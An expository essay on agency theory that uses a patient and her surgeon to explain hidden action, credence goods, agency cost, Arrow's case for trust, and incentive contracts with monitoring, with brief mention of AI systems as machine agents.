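# Delegating decisions to specialists who cannot be fully checked: trust, incentives, inspection and insurance for human and machine agents

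## What delegating to a specialist involves

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party, the agent, makes decisions for another person or organisation, the principal. The arrangement is old and very common. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, found elements of it in essentially every contract and in the relation between a state and the people it governs. An AI system that makes decisions or takes actions on a principal's behalf is a machine agent. Many principals choose a specialised agent because it has knowledge or skills they lack, but without that knowledge or skill they cannot fully check its work.

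### A patient and a surgeon

A patient goes to hospital with abdominal pain. A surgeon examines her, reads the scan and recommends removing her appendix. The patient is the principal and the surgeon is her agent. The decision to operate is formally the patient's, but she has almost nothing to base it on except the surgeon's opinion. Once she is under anaesthetic, the surgeon will make many more decisions that she will never hear about.

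After a surgeon removes her appendix, a patient will not know how carefully the surgeon operated or whether the scan really called for an operation. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, calls the first problem hidden action and the second hidden information. In hidden action, the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did, typically how much effort or care the agent took. In hidden information, the agent acts on something that the agent has observed and the principal has not, so the principal may see the act and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

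Hidden action and hidden information also occur outside medicine. Shareholders cannot watch in detail how managers run their company, and a landlord cannot see how hard a sharecropper works. Both are cases of hidden action. Arrow also counted a careless driver as the agent of the person the driver runs into, since the driver's care affects the victim, who cannot easily observe it. He admitted that this was an odd use of language. His example of hidden information was a socialist economy, where factory managers know more than the central planners about what their factories could produce. A manager has some reason to keep quiet, because a low target is easier to meet. Economists often call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection", but Arrow thought these insurance terms fit only special cases.

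Medicine seems to involve both hidden action and hidden information. Arrow listed the relation between physician and patient under hidden action and called it a "notorious case" of it. But he attributed the patient's inability to check the physician to the physician's superior knowledge, which would still be an obstacle if the patient watched every minute of the treatment. A camera in the operating theatre would reveal some of what the surgeon does, but it would not help the patient read a scan.

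### Why a good result proves so little

A patient cannot reliably infer from her own recovery how carefully her surgeon worked, because careful surgery sometimes fails and careless surgery sometimes succeeds. Arrow made this point in setting out the theory, writing that the problem of hidden action arises only because the agent's action affects the outcome without completely determining it. In terms of probability, the outcome is a random variable and the agent's action shifts its distribution. More effort raises the chance of doing better than any given level, but it does not guarantee a good outcome.

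Surgical outcomes depend partly on luck, so a patient can learn little from her own outcome about whether her surgeon was careless. Suppose that one surgeon in ten is careless, and that complications affect 5% of a careful surgeon's patients and 15% of a careless surgeon's. Even though carelessness triples the risk, by Bayes' rule a complication raises the chance that the patient's surgeon was careless only from 10% to 25%. If she blames the surgeon, she will be wrong three times out of four. She would learn even less from a smooth recovery, which lowers the chance from 10% to about 9%.

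A hospital can judge a surgeon's care better than the patient can, because it sees the outcomes of many operations and she sees only the outcome of her own appendectomy. Over a hundred operations, the careful surgeon would have about five complications and the careless one about fifteen, and chance seldom closes a gap of that size. The hospital must still allow for the possibility that one surgeon takes the harder cases.

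### Credence goods

A specialist's decision can be hard to judge even when luck plays no part in the outcome. If appendix operations never went wrong, a patient could be delighted that her pain was gone and still not know whether she had needed the operation, because the pain might have passed without it.

Services like this are credence goods: the buyer cannot judge their quality, or whether they were necessary, even after receiving them. The term goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Three years earlier, the economist Phillip Nelson had distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge by using them. A coat is roughly a search good and a restaurant meal an experience good. Darby and Karni added goods whose quality stays unclear even after use. *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann,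 Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023) quotes their definition, which covers qualities that "although worthwhile, cannot be evaluated in normal use". The accompanying example is the removal of an appendix. Whether the operation has the advantages the surgeon claims depends on whether the appendix was diseased, and someone has to pay for further information, such as a pathologist's report, to find out.

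In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey of research on credence goods, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways a specialist can take advantage of a client. Undertreatment is providing a simple service when the client needs an elaborate one, overtreatment is providing an elaborate service when a simple one would do, and overcharging is billing for an elaborate service when the client needed and received a simple one. The client can observe only whether the problem is still there. This gives some protection against undertreatment, since a patient who is still in pain knows that something is wrong, although luck can also affect whether the problem goes away. Overtreatment is harder to detect because a patient who has had too much treatment feels just as cured as one who has had the right amount, so observing the result offers no protection against it.

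Overcharging depends on whether the client can see what the specialist did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate this with the old advice that motorists should ask the mechanic for the part that was removed. This solves the problem of hidden action, because a mechanic who has to hand over the old part cannot bill for a replacement that never happened. It also guards against unnecessary repairs, but only if the motorist can tell a worn part from a sound one, which is a lot to assume. A motorist who knows nothing about cars can confirm that the part was replaced but not that it needed replacing. A patient with medical training, however, may face no credence problem at all, so whether an operation is a credence good depends partly on what the patient knows.

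Much of this literature is about fraud, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in skill between experts because they consider these less specific to credence goods. Whether the cause is fraud or poor skill matters less to the patient. An honest surgeon with poor judgement can remove a healthy appendix as easily as a greedy one can, and the patient is no better able to detect the error than the fraud.

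### Agency cost

Principals do not usually sit and accept all this. They pay for checks, and agents go to some expense to reassure them. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gathered these expenses, together with the harm that remains, under the name of agency cost. Their own subject was the manager who runs a company partly owned by outside shareholders, but they thought the problem existed in all organisations and all cooperative efforts. (They mention the co-authoring of their own paper.) Agency cost is the sum of:

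- monitoring costs, which the principal pays to keep an eye on the agent;
- bonding costs, which the agent pays to guarantee good conduct, or to guarantee compensation for bad conduct;
- the residual loss, which is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

Jensen and Meckling used "monitoring" broadly, to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. A narrower definition, close to Arrow's, is more useful for comparing pay with inspection as remedies. In this sense, monitoring is any gathering of information about the agent's conduct beyond the final outcome.

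Suppose a hospital employs a surgeon who performs some operations badly or unnecessarily. The hospital can pay a second surgeon to review the case files. To reassure the hospital, the first surgeon pays $5,000 a year for an outside audit of the results, which is a bonding cost. The figures below, in thousands of dollars a year, are invented, but they follow Jensen and Meckling's assumption that each extra dollar of monitoring prevents less harm than the one before.

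| Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 75 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 70 |
| 30 | 5 | 39 | 74 |
| 40 | 5 | 36 | 81 |

The first $10,000 of review prevents $40,000 of harm and the second prevents $15,000, so both are worth buying. The third prevents only $6,000. It still improves the surgeon's decisions, but it leaves the hospital worse off because the total cost rises from $70,000 to $74,000. Of the levels in the table, the hospital should therefore choose $20,000 of review and accept $45,000 of harm from bad decisions.

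How much harm the hospital should accept depends on the price of checking. If the same reviews cost half as much, the hospital would reach its lowest total by also buying the third round. The residual loss would then be $39,000 and the total $59,000. Cheaper checking would therefore save the hospital money and spare some patients harm.

Jensen and Meckling called agency costs an unavoidable result of the agency relationship, inefficient only by comparison with a world in which obedience could be secured free or at lower cost. They also thought that someone would have good reason to keep these costs low. In their main example, an owner-manager sells part of a company to outsiders. The buyers foresee that the manager will now spend more of the company's money on comforts, so they pay less for their shares, and the seller bears the whole cost. This result depends on buyers estimating the loss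 correctly on average, which investors in a competitive stock market can perhaps do. A patient has no means of estimating the risk of overtreatment, so she can hardly demand a discount for it.

### Why checking is hard

A principal may fail to check a specialist's work because they cannot see it, do not have enough time, or would not understand what they saw. These problems call for different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because they can occur together, as they do for a patient under anaesthetic.

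Recordings, logs and witnesses help when the problem is that the principal cannot see the act. A landlord who could watch the tenant would know at once whether the tenant was digging. Ross observed that if the fee could depend directly on the act, the theory would lose much of its interest, because the principal could set a fee that forced the act he wanted. That is true as long as the principal knows which act to want, as the landlord does. A patient cannot offer to pay only for the correct operation, because she does not know which operation that is, or whether she needs one.

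Lack of time is a separate obstacle to checking. A head of surgery may understand and have access to every case file in the department, but still be unable to read them all without giving up surgery. A programmer may likewise lack the time to review all the code a machine agent wrote overnight. Ross noted that monitoring an agent might be feasible in principle but not economically viable. Full checking would use up the time that delegating was supposed to save. The natural response is to check a sample, or to find a way of checking that takes less time than doing the work.

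Neither remedy helps much when the principal lacks the specialist's knowledge, which is the obstacle that specialisation creates. Some delegation involves no such gap. A lawyer who types well may still hire a typist, and can spot the typing errors. But Ross pointed out that for some questions the whole reason for having an agent is that the agent has better or finer information. In those cases, more watching is of little use. A patient given a film of her operation, the complete hospital record and a free month to study them would still be about as unsure whether her appendix had to come out.

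She could ask another surgeon. This is often sensible, particularly if the second surgeon earns nothing from the operation, and two surgeons are less likely to make the same mistake than one is to make it alone. But the second surgeon is another agent she can't check any better than the first, so she still has to decide how far to believe the second opinion.

The patient has four main options. She can trust the surgeon, relying on good conduct that she can neither check nor enforce. She or the hospital can offer incentives by tying the surgeon's pay to the patient's results. Someone competent can inspect all or a sample of the surgeon's decisions and penalise any failures they find. Or she can accept that the surgeon will sometimes fail and arrange insurance, so that somebody else bears the cost.

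## Arrow's view: where checking fails, trust must take its place

Trust is the patient's cheapest option, though it seems the least satisfactory. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that patients rely on their doctors' good faith because nobody will insure them against treatment that fails, and that many peculiarities of the medical profession exist to make this reliance possible.

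### The insurance that patients cannot buy

A patient risks falling ill and, once ill, not recovering. Health insurance covers part of the cost of falling ill by paying medical bills, but it does not compensate her if the treatment does no good. What Arrow called ideal insurance would also compensate her for that, so in effect she would pay only for results.

Suppose an operation costs $9,000 to provide and has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit that the patient values at $20,000. On average it is worth $12,000 to her, more than it costs. A cautious patient might still refuse, because she would have a 40% chance of paying $9,000 for no benefit. If the surgeon instead charges $15,000 when the operation works and nothing when it doesn't, the surgeon still receives $9,000 per operation on average, while the patient either has a net gain of $5,000 or loses nothing.

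The surgeon now bears the risk and may not want it either. Arrow suggested that insurance companies could take it over and spread it across many operations, under contracts with either the doctors or the patients. The surgeon would still know more than the patient, but the patient would not need to judge the advice because she would lose nothing if it was bad.

Arrow explains that such policies are missing because results depend partly on luck. An insurer who sees only the result cannot tell whether the surgeon could have avoided a failure, so a policy that pays either way weakens the surgeon's reason to take care. Paying by results also rewards unnecessary treatment, because the surgeon would collect $15,000 even if the patient's pain would have passed anyway. So ideal insurance makes the patient's ignorance harmless only if the insurer knows more than she does.

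### Belief in place of observation

Without a guarantee of results, the patient wants some assurance that the doctor is at least using his knowledge for her benefit. She cannot fully enforce a standard of care because she knows less than he does. Arrow wrote that she therefore partly replaces observation with a "generalized belief in the ability of the physician". In footnotes, Arrow added that she could still pay for further opinions, and that long experience of a seller gives a buyer some check on whether trust is justified.

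In another footnote, Arrow wrote that he thought doctors at some time in the past may not have known much more than their patients. This made no difference to his economic argument, because the market depends on what both sides believe. But it means that patients can trust a profession that lacks the knowledge to deserve it.

Because of the same inequality, the patient cannot choose between treatments, so she delegates the choice to the doctor, who has to show that he is choosing in her interest. According to Arrow, this is why doctors avoided looking like businessmen. They did not advertise or openly compete on price, they were supposed to give advice without regard to their own earnings, and they treated some poor patients for free. He suggested that the same suspicion of profit helped explain why for-profit hospitals had only about 3% of beds in 1958, but he also offered a simpler explanation,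 that subsidies made the other hospitals cheaper.

These signals are easy to fake. A greedy surgeon can refrain from advertising as easily as an honest one, and Arrow wrote that the doctor must not act "or at least appear to act" as if he were maximising his income. Both parties can still learn from the signals what conduct to expect. Arrow compared them to Thomas Schelling's focal points, which allow two people who cannot communicate to coordinate because one course of action stands out.

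The need to signal loyalty can also lead a doctor to overtreat, even if he isn't greedy. The safest way for him to look loyal is to give whatever treatment society currently regards as best. If he proposes something cheaper, even to save the patient money, he risks being suspected of letting her down.

### From doctors to agents in general

Arrow extended the argument beyond medicine in a short 1968 comment, *The Economics of Moral Hazard: Further Comment*. He was replying to the economist Mark Pauly, who had argued that insured patients use more care because it costs them less, and that this was rational behaviour, not "moral perfidy". Arrow thought it could be both, and gave the example of Judas, who profited from his betrayal.

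Latsis and Repapis quote Arrow's reply at length in *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modelling*. Arrow listed three ways to stop insured patients from using too much care: the insurer could check the bills and refuse unusual items, rely on doctors' professional ethics, or rely on patients to respect accepted norms. The first is inspection, so he was not offering trust as the only remedy.

He then turned to principals and agents of every kind. His argument has four steps:

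1. A principal often chooses an agent for the agent's specialised knowledge.
2. The principal can therefore never completely check the agent's work.
3. Insurance against the agent's failure is therefore hard to get.
4. A successful economy therefore depends on agents who do not cheat even when cheating would pay.

In 1963 Arrow emphasized the patient's belief that her doctor is competent. By 1968 his emphasis had moved to honesty, and he described an agent who "will not cheat". Neither quality guarantees the other, so a patient who relies on her surgeon's good faith is not protected against his ignorance.

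Brooks (2018), in *Loyalty and Agency in Economic Theory*, stresses that Arrow meant people who keep their word in spite of their self-interest, not people who are honest as a long-term strategy. The only evidence Arrow mentioned that economies need such people was that many writers had blamed economic backwardness partly on a lack of trust. This evidence is weak because prosperity might just as easily be the cause of trust.

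In *The Limits of Organization* (1974) Arrow added that relying on other people's word saves a lot of trouble, but that trust is very hard to buy. If you have to buy it, "you already have some doubts about what you've ...". A hospital can pay surgeons extra for careful work that it can see, but if it offers extra pay for good faith in work that it cannot see, every surgeon will claim the money. Arrow also described trust as an externality, meaning that its benefits and costs reach people outside the transaction. A surgeon who cheats patients makes them warier of other surgeons too, and does not pay for that damage.

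### What is supposed to keep specialists honest

If principals cannot simply buy good faith, training may be one way to produce it. The economist George Akerlof, whose work Brooks summarises, observed that people's experiences change their values, and that military academies and prestigious universities teach loyalty along with technical skills. Akerlof also thought that for many people the easiest way to appear honest was to be honest. So professional ethics may keep a specialist working when nobody is looking. In *Trust in Agency*, Casadesus-Masanell (2004) analysed how norms, ethical standards and altruism could each lead an agent on a fixed payment to work without further incentives.

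Licensing addresses competence more than character. Arrow thought the state could exclude everyone without a licence, certify the qualified and let the public choose, or do nothing. The choice should depend on how hard it is for buyers to choose unaided and how much a mistake would hurt them. He saw a clear consensus that doing nothing would be intolerable in medicine. But the economist Reuben Kessel pointed out to him that a licence guarantees only that a doctor was once trained, not that the doctor has kept up with changes in medicine.

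Reputation can provide some of the assurance that a licence does not. Klein (2001), in *The demand for and supply of assurance*, used reputation to argue against Arrow's claim that markets cannot trade in trust. A driver whose car breaks down far from home can go to a garage in a national chain, because the chain sends "mystery shoppers" to catch dishonest branches. A customer who rarely buys ulcer medicine can rely on a pharmacy that deals with the manufacturer regularly. Consumers Union tests products and sells the results. Klein concluded that governments should repeal quality and safety restrictions, including occupational licences.

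His examples show that firms can make money by reassuring people. But the garage chain reassures customers by providing evidence about its branches and threatening to punish them, and both depend on someone being able to recognise bad work. Arrow was concerned with good conduct in cases where nobody can. *Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) notes that a lawyer can build a reputation for honesty more easily if the clients are other lawyers. Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard when clients know less about the work.

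A hospital or licensing board knows more than the patient and can judge on her behalf. The sociologist Susan Shapiro saw a paradox in this. She wrote in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) that "the guardians of trust are themselves trustees", and argued that adding guardians creates new opportunities for abuse. A patient who trusts her surgeon because of the board must also trust the board. This may still be an improvement, because journalists and courts can watch one board more easily than the thousands of surgeons it covers.

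### Licensing as monopoly

Some economists had a less flattering explanation for the medical profession's customs. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets studied data from before the Second World War and argued that doctors earned more because licensing and limited places at medical school kept competitors out. Kessel argued that doctors charged rich patients more than poor ones to extract as much as each could pay, as a monopolist would. In his account, organised medicine fought prepaid health plans to protect these profits, and treated the poor free to appease public opinion.

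Arrow answered that patients at every income level almost certainly reacted too weakly to price for doctors to be charging what a profit-maximising monopolist would. If doctors raised their fees by 10% and patients bought only 5% less care, doctors would take in about 4.5% more money for less work. A monopolist would therefore keep raising the price until buyers reacted more strongly. Arrow also argued that if doctors gave free care to appease the public, then public opinion and ethics were already affecting what they did, so a model of pure profit-seeking was incomplete.

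This shows at most that doctors did not fully exploit their monopoly, not that keeping competitors out was good for patients. Arrow conceded that existing doctors gained from restricted entry, that opposition to prepaid plans had sometimes been coercive, and that the licensing laws reserved some tasks, such as immunisation, for expensive doctors even though less-trained people could do them.

Arrow's main defence was that, although doctors might want the restrictions, the public pressure needed to achieve them "must come from deeper causes", namely patients' uncertainty about quality. This fits his wider thesis that when a market fails, society tends to notice the gap and other institutions develop to fill it. The thesis needs some caution, because a useful institution may exist for other reasons. The public may have supported licensing because it feared quacks, or because doctors told it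 to.

The two explanations are compatible, since a licence can reassure patients and enrich doctors at once. Certification informs patients without excluding anyone, so knowing whether it would reassure them as well as a licence does would help to separate the explanations. Arrow remarked that nobody seemed to have discussed this seriously for medicine.

### Trust as calculation

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how businesses protect themselves from cheating, thought the word "trust" did not belong in the analysis of commerce. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber quote him as writing in 1993 that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms." In his view, people in business rely on each other when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss, and calling this trust adds nothing. He reserved the word for relationships between family and friends, in which people deliberately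 refrain from monitoring each other and assume good intentions when things go wrong.

The calculation that Williamson had in mind is simple. Let *r* be the probability that the agent behaves well, *G* the principal's gain if so, and *L* the size of the loss if not. The principal should rely on the agent when

*rG* > (1 − *r*)*L*.

If the patient would gain $20,000 from good treatment and lose $30,000 from bad treatment, she should go ahead when she thinks the surgeon is more than 60% likely to treat her well.

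Williamson's critic Richard Craswell replied that we should distinguish trust as a way of behaving from trust as an explanation of that behaviour. We can observe that the patient relies on her surgeon and still ask why. This clears up some of the confusion, but Arrow could give a better answer, that perhaps only the patient calculates. She estimates how likely the surgeon is to behave well when he could get away with behaving badly. If every surgeon cheated whenever he stood to gain, *r* would be zero in cases where nobody could catch him, and she should not have the operation.

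People who calculate their own advantage can even have reason to seek out agents who don't. Brooks describes an argument by Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers that companies may do better under managers who keep promises even when breaking them would be profitable. Employees and suppliers are then more willing to make investments that pay off only if the company keeps its word.

Williamson could reply that surgeons calculate too, and that regulation and professional culture merely make honesty more likely to serve their interests. He did recognise that such surroundings affect behaviour. The dispute then becomes an empirical one about what specialists do when their interests conflict with their clients' and they are unlikely to be found out.

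### Legal duty

Lawyers have long treated agents as fiduciaries, people who owe a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber argue that economists created much of the agency problem by leaving this duty out of their models. They add it to a standard model and show that, under certain conditions, an agent paid a fixed wage, with no bonus for results, will still take the right amount of care.

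In their model the principal receives *V* if the work succeeds and a smaller amount *v* if it fails. More care by the agent makes success more likely. After a success nobody investigates. After a failure, a court discovers with probability *b* how much care the agent took, and an agent who fell short of the legal standard pays a penalty

*F* = *m*(*V* − *v*),

where *m* = 1 means compensating the principal for exactly what the failure cost. If *m* is large enough, given *b*, the agent prefers to meet the standard. Nobody then ever pays the penalty, and the agent does not have to bear the risk that comes with payment by results.

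Whether the threat of damages makes a surgeon careful depends on how often courts recognise carelessness, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a failed operation costs the patient $100,000, a careful surgeon fails 5% of the time and a careless one 15%, and care takes effort worth $4,000 to the surgeon. Care saves the patient $10,000 on average, so it is worth taking. If courts always recognised carelessness after a failure and awarded full compensation, a careless surgeon would save $4,000 of effort but pay an average of $15,000 in damages. If they recognised it after only one failure in ten, he would pay an average of $1,500, and carelessness would be profitable. To deter him, courts would then have to award more than about $267,000, or 2.7 times the harm.

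So courts do not need to be perfect, which is a real problem for the view that imperfect checking leaves only trust. But the model assumes that when the court does see what the surgeon did, it knows whether this was good enough, which the patient does not. Real judges know little about surgery and have to ask other surgeons.

The model is weaker still against overtreatment, because the court investigates only after a bad result. If a surgeon removes a healthy appendix without complications, the court does not investigate, so no penalty, however large, would deter the surgeon. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber also analyse agents who misrepresent their own abilities, but there too an investigation follows only a poor outcome.

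They admit that law is not enough everywhere, because breaches of duty are hard to detect and harder to prove, agents may be unable to pay, and going to court is expensive. They expect social norms and reputation to make up some of the difference. In a footnote they add that where nobody can observe what an agent does, there may be only social incentives for trust, and without them trade would break down. This is very close to Arrow's position, and the disagreement is partly about the meaning of "trust". They count a principal as trusting whenever she pays a fixed wage and expects good conduct, even if fear of a lawsuit produces it, whereas Arrow uses the word only for relying on conduct that cannot be enforced.

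### Does the conclusion follow?

Arrow's four steps do not show that a principal who cannot completely check an agent must trust the agent. The principal may be able to check some things and penalize the agent for any faults that are discovered. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, lists insurance, monitoring, sanctions, rewards and litigation as imperfect alternatives to trust.

James's own model shows how an imperfect check can reduce the need for good faith. An agent earns a fixed wage *w* and could save some effort by shirking. The principal monitors him and refuses to pay if she catches him shirking, which happens with probability *p*. An agent who shirks therefore loses *pw* on average, and also feels any discomfort he has at breaking his promise. Suppose the surgeon's fee is $20,000 and shirking would save him $4,000 worth of effort. If monitoring catches 10% of shirkers,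 he expects to lose $2,000, so he will shirk unless his discomfort outweighs the remaining $2,000 gain. If it catches a little over 20%, he has no reason to shirk even if he has no conscience.

It also does not follow that insurance is impossible when a specialist cannot be fully checked. An insurer could pay a surgeon's patients for every complication, whatever the cause, without having to establish fault. This might make surgeons less careful and the policy expensive. Those are serious drawbacks, but they do not rule insurance out. Arrow himself wrote in 1963 that the practical limits of insurance did not undermine the case for having much more of it.

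Arrow's conclusion needs the further premise that some decisions remain in which the agent could profit by cheating and would probably get away with it, even after the principal has made every check, payment, penalty and insurance contract worth its cost. This is plausible for many specialists. The outcome in James's example depends on *p*, which is close to zero if no inspector can recognise an unnecessary operation, no matter how many operations the inspector watches. The premise is much less plausible for the sharecropper, whose work the landlord can judge.

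On this reading, trust is needed for whatever the other remedies don't cover, which varies with the kind of work. Arrow's wording mostly fits this modest reading. He said that the principal cannot *completely* check, that belief replaces observation *in part*, and that controls outside the price system are essential "to some extent". He counted external rules as well as moral principles among these controls.

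Even where there is nothing to rely on but trust, the agent may not deserve it. If the patient needs a 60% chance of good treatment but thinks the chance is 40%, she should refuse the operation, unless refusing is even more dangerous. Arrow explains why an economy with trustworthy agents would do better than one without them, but his argument gives a particular patient no reason to think her surgeon is trustworthy.

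Trust may also depend on how much checking goes on. *To Trust or to Monitor* (Huang, 2008) models agents who become trustworthy to the extent that they benefit from it. In the model, they become less trustworthy as monitoring gets cheaper, which can raise the total cost of getting them to behave well. If real surgeons respond this way, a hospital that inspects more operations may get worse conduct in the ones it doesn't inspect.

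## The incentive view: pay by results and by whatever else can be observed

A patient has to rely on her surgeon's good faith only where carelessness or dishonesty would benefit him. Contract theorists, economists who study agreements between principals and agents, try to change these incentives. If the surgeon earns enough extra when his patients do well, careful work becomes his best choice. The patient can then count on it without watching him or knowing anything about surgery.

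### Making good conduct the agent's best choice

Arrow set out the standard model of hidden action in 1984. The agent chooses an action *a*, such as how much care to take. The action and luck together produce an outcome *x*, which in the simplest case is a sum of money. Before the agent acts, the principal announces a fee function *s*(*x*), which fixes the fee for every possible outcome. She keeps the rest, *x* − *s*(*x*). The agent then chooses the action that maximises

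E[*V*(*s*(*x*))] − *W*(*a*),

where *V* is the value he places on income, *W* is the burden of the action, and E stands for the average over everything that luck might do.

The principal can do this calculation too, so she can predict which action each fee function will produce, and she chooses the function that leaves her best off. The function must also let the agent expect to do at least as well as he could elsewhere, or he will turn the work down. This requirement is called the participation constraint.

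Consider again the surgeon whose operations fail 5% of the time if he is careful and 15% if he is careless, and suppose the effort of being careful is equivalent to losing $4,000. Care raises his chance of success by ten percentage points, so a bonus for success gives him a reason to take care once it exceeds $40,000. Suppose also that he would accept an average of $12,000 for a careful operation. A $40,000 bonus would bring him $38,000 on average, so the hospital can charge him $26,000 per operation up front. He then gains $14,000 when an operation succeeds and loses $26,000 when it fails.

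Pay by results is especially attractive for specialised agents because it can also deal with hidden information. A patient who pays for recovery does not need to know which operation is the right one. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts* (1987), point out that the hidden-action model formally covers an agent who learns something privately before deciding what to do. The principal cares only about how the agent's whole way of deciding changes the odds of each outcome. A surgeon who earns more when patients recover has a reason to read the scan properly as well as to operate carefully.

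Whoever designs the fee still has to know how often careful and careless surgeons fail, because the $40,000 bonus depends on those rates. A hospital with good records might be able to estimate them, but a patient could not.

### Why the agent cannot simply bear all the risk

If the agent did not mind risk, the problem would have a trivial solution. The principal would take a fixed amount *c* and leave the agent everything else:

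*s*(*x*) = *x* − *c*.

Arrow's example is a landlord who charges a fixed rent. The tenant keeps the whole harvest, so he gains the full value of any extra work, and the landlord has no reason to care whether the tenant works. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that even perfect monitoring of a risk-neutral agent brings no gain.

But everyone dislikes risks that are large compared with their wealth. Arrow remarked that the president of a large corporation can hardly cover its losses. The surgeon in the example would lose $26,000 on one operation in twenty even if he never made a mistake. He would probably demand a higher average fee to accept this risk, and might avoid the patients most likely to do badly.

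The best contract is therefore a compromise in which the agent bears enough of the risk to have some reason to take care, and the principal bears the rest. In general, the agent then takes less care than they would have agreed on if the principal could observe that care. Health insurers make a similar compromise when they require patients to pay a share of each bill.

### Using other evidence

A principal who can observe something besides the outcome can often get a better compromise. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), worked out when. Let *y* be an extra signal, such as a nurse's report on the operation. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of *x* and *y* can be split into two factors,

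*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*),

because the agent's action then affects only the second factor, which does not contain *y*. Anyone who knows *x* would learn nothing more about the action from *y*. In every other case the signal is informative. Holmstrom proved that, under fairly general conditions, a contract that uses *y* can make both parties better off than the best contract based on *x* alone if and only if *y* is informative. It does not matter how noisy the signal is.

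His example is a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine may also fail because of a component he cannot control. If the owner can find out which component failed, she should pay him more when it was that one. His pay then depends less on things outside his control, so the owner can get the same effort for less money. Other agents' results can serve the same purpose. If every surgeon in a city has more complications one winter, a hospital learns more about one surgeon's care by comparing him with the others than by holding him to a fixed standard.

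In the model, the principal can already work out what the agent will do, but Harris and Raviv explained that she still needs evidence because the reward has to be attached to something observable. This is why an employer might pay for monitoring even when everyone knows that an employee is shirking. Harris and Raviv also found that, under certain assumptions, the best contract gives the agent his normal pay if the monitor's reading is acceptable and a lower fixed amount if it isn't, which might mean dismissal. A car warranty works like this, because the seller pays for repairs only if the service record shows that the owner has looked after the car.

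Holmstrom's theorem assumes that a signal costs nothing to collect or write into the contract, and it does not show how much the signal is worth, so it does not imply that principals should monitor everything. Holmstrom noted that the principal could save money by monitoring only after bad outcomes, or at random. The principal must also know how likely each reading of the signal is under good and bad conduct. A patient would not know this, so she could not base a fee on a film of her operation.

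### What better monitoring is worth

A simple version of the model puts a value on better information. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a contract in which the agent receives a fixed payment plus a constant share α of measured output. Suppose that output equals effort *a* plus luck, that the luck averages zero with variance *v*, and that effort costs the agent *a*²/2. Let *r* measure how much he dislikes risk. The best share follows in three steps:

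1. An extra unit of effort earns the agent α and costs him *a*, so he works until *a* = α.
2. The risk in his pay is worth −*r*α²*v*/2 to him. The joint surplus, which is what principal and agent gain between them, is therefore α − α²/2 − *r*α²*v*/2. The fixed payment drops out because it only moves money from one to the other.
3. The surplus is greatest when 1 − α − *rv*α = 0, which gives α = 1/(1 + *rv*) and a surplus of 1/(2(1 + *rv*)).

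For an agent with *r* = 2, the results are:

| Noise variance *v* | Agent's share α | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

Better monitoring that cuts the noise from 1 to 0.5 raises the agent's share from a third to a half. It also raises the surplus by 0.083, which is the most that the principal and agent together should pay for the better monitoring. Removing the noise completely would be worth four times as much. If *r* were zero, the surplus would be 0.5 however noisy the measure was, which agrees with Harris and Raviv's result that monitoring a risk-neutral agent is pointless.

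Comparing the agent with others can reduce the noise. In a similar model, Hart and Holmstrom show that comparing the agent's output with an index whose correlation with it is ρ multiplies the noise variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of about 0.71 would halve the variance.

The assumption that the agent receives a constant share needs defending, because in theory the principal can do much better. The economist James Mirrlees showed that if luck follows a normal distribution, the principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal result by paying a flat fee and imposing a ruinous penalty after extremely bad outcomes. A diligent agent would almost never suffer the penalty. Hart and Holmstrom objected that this scheme works only if the principal knows the odds and the agent's preferences exactly. The scheme also works badly if the agent can watch his results build up during the week, because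 he will wait to see whether he needs to work. A constant share gives him the same reason to work whatever has happened so far. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved in 1987 that a constant share is the best contract for one class of agents who can adjust their effort continuously.

### Repeated dealings

A principal who deals with the same agent many times can use the whole record. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, considered arrangements that would benefit both sides but would collapse in a single dealing, because one side would gain by cheating. He proved that if the relationship lasts long enough, the two sides can come within any small amount ε of the benefits of such an arrangement, using strategies that neither side could gain more than ε by abandoning.

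Arrow explained how this can work. The principal keeps a running total of outcomes and imposes a severe penalty if it ever falls too far below what a diligent agent would produce. If shirking reduces the average outcome by 0.2 per period and luck has a standard deviation of 1 per period, a shirker is 5 behind after 25 periods, which is only one standard deviation of the total. After 400 periods he is 80 behind, which is four standard deviations. With a suitable allowance for bad luck, the principal will rarely punish a diligent agent but will eventually catch anyone who keeps shirking.

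Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, described a practical version, which he compared to a quality-control chart. The principal periodically reviews the agent's cumulative results. A new review period begins after a good review, but after a bad one both sides temporarily return to the less efficient terms they would use if they dealt only once. No court has to enforce the arrangement, but both sides must care enough about the future, so it gives little incentive to a surgeon who is about to retire.

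Hart and Holmstrom saw little reason to believe that incentives are costless in practice, even in long relationships. There may also be limited room to improve the reviews. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) studied schemes in which the principal keeps the performance signals private. They found that, under certain conditions, these schemes gain little over schemes that use the same signals publicly.

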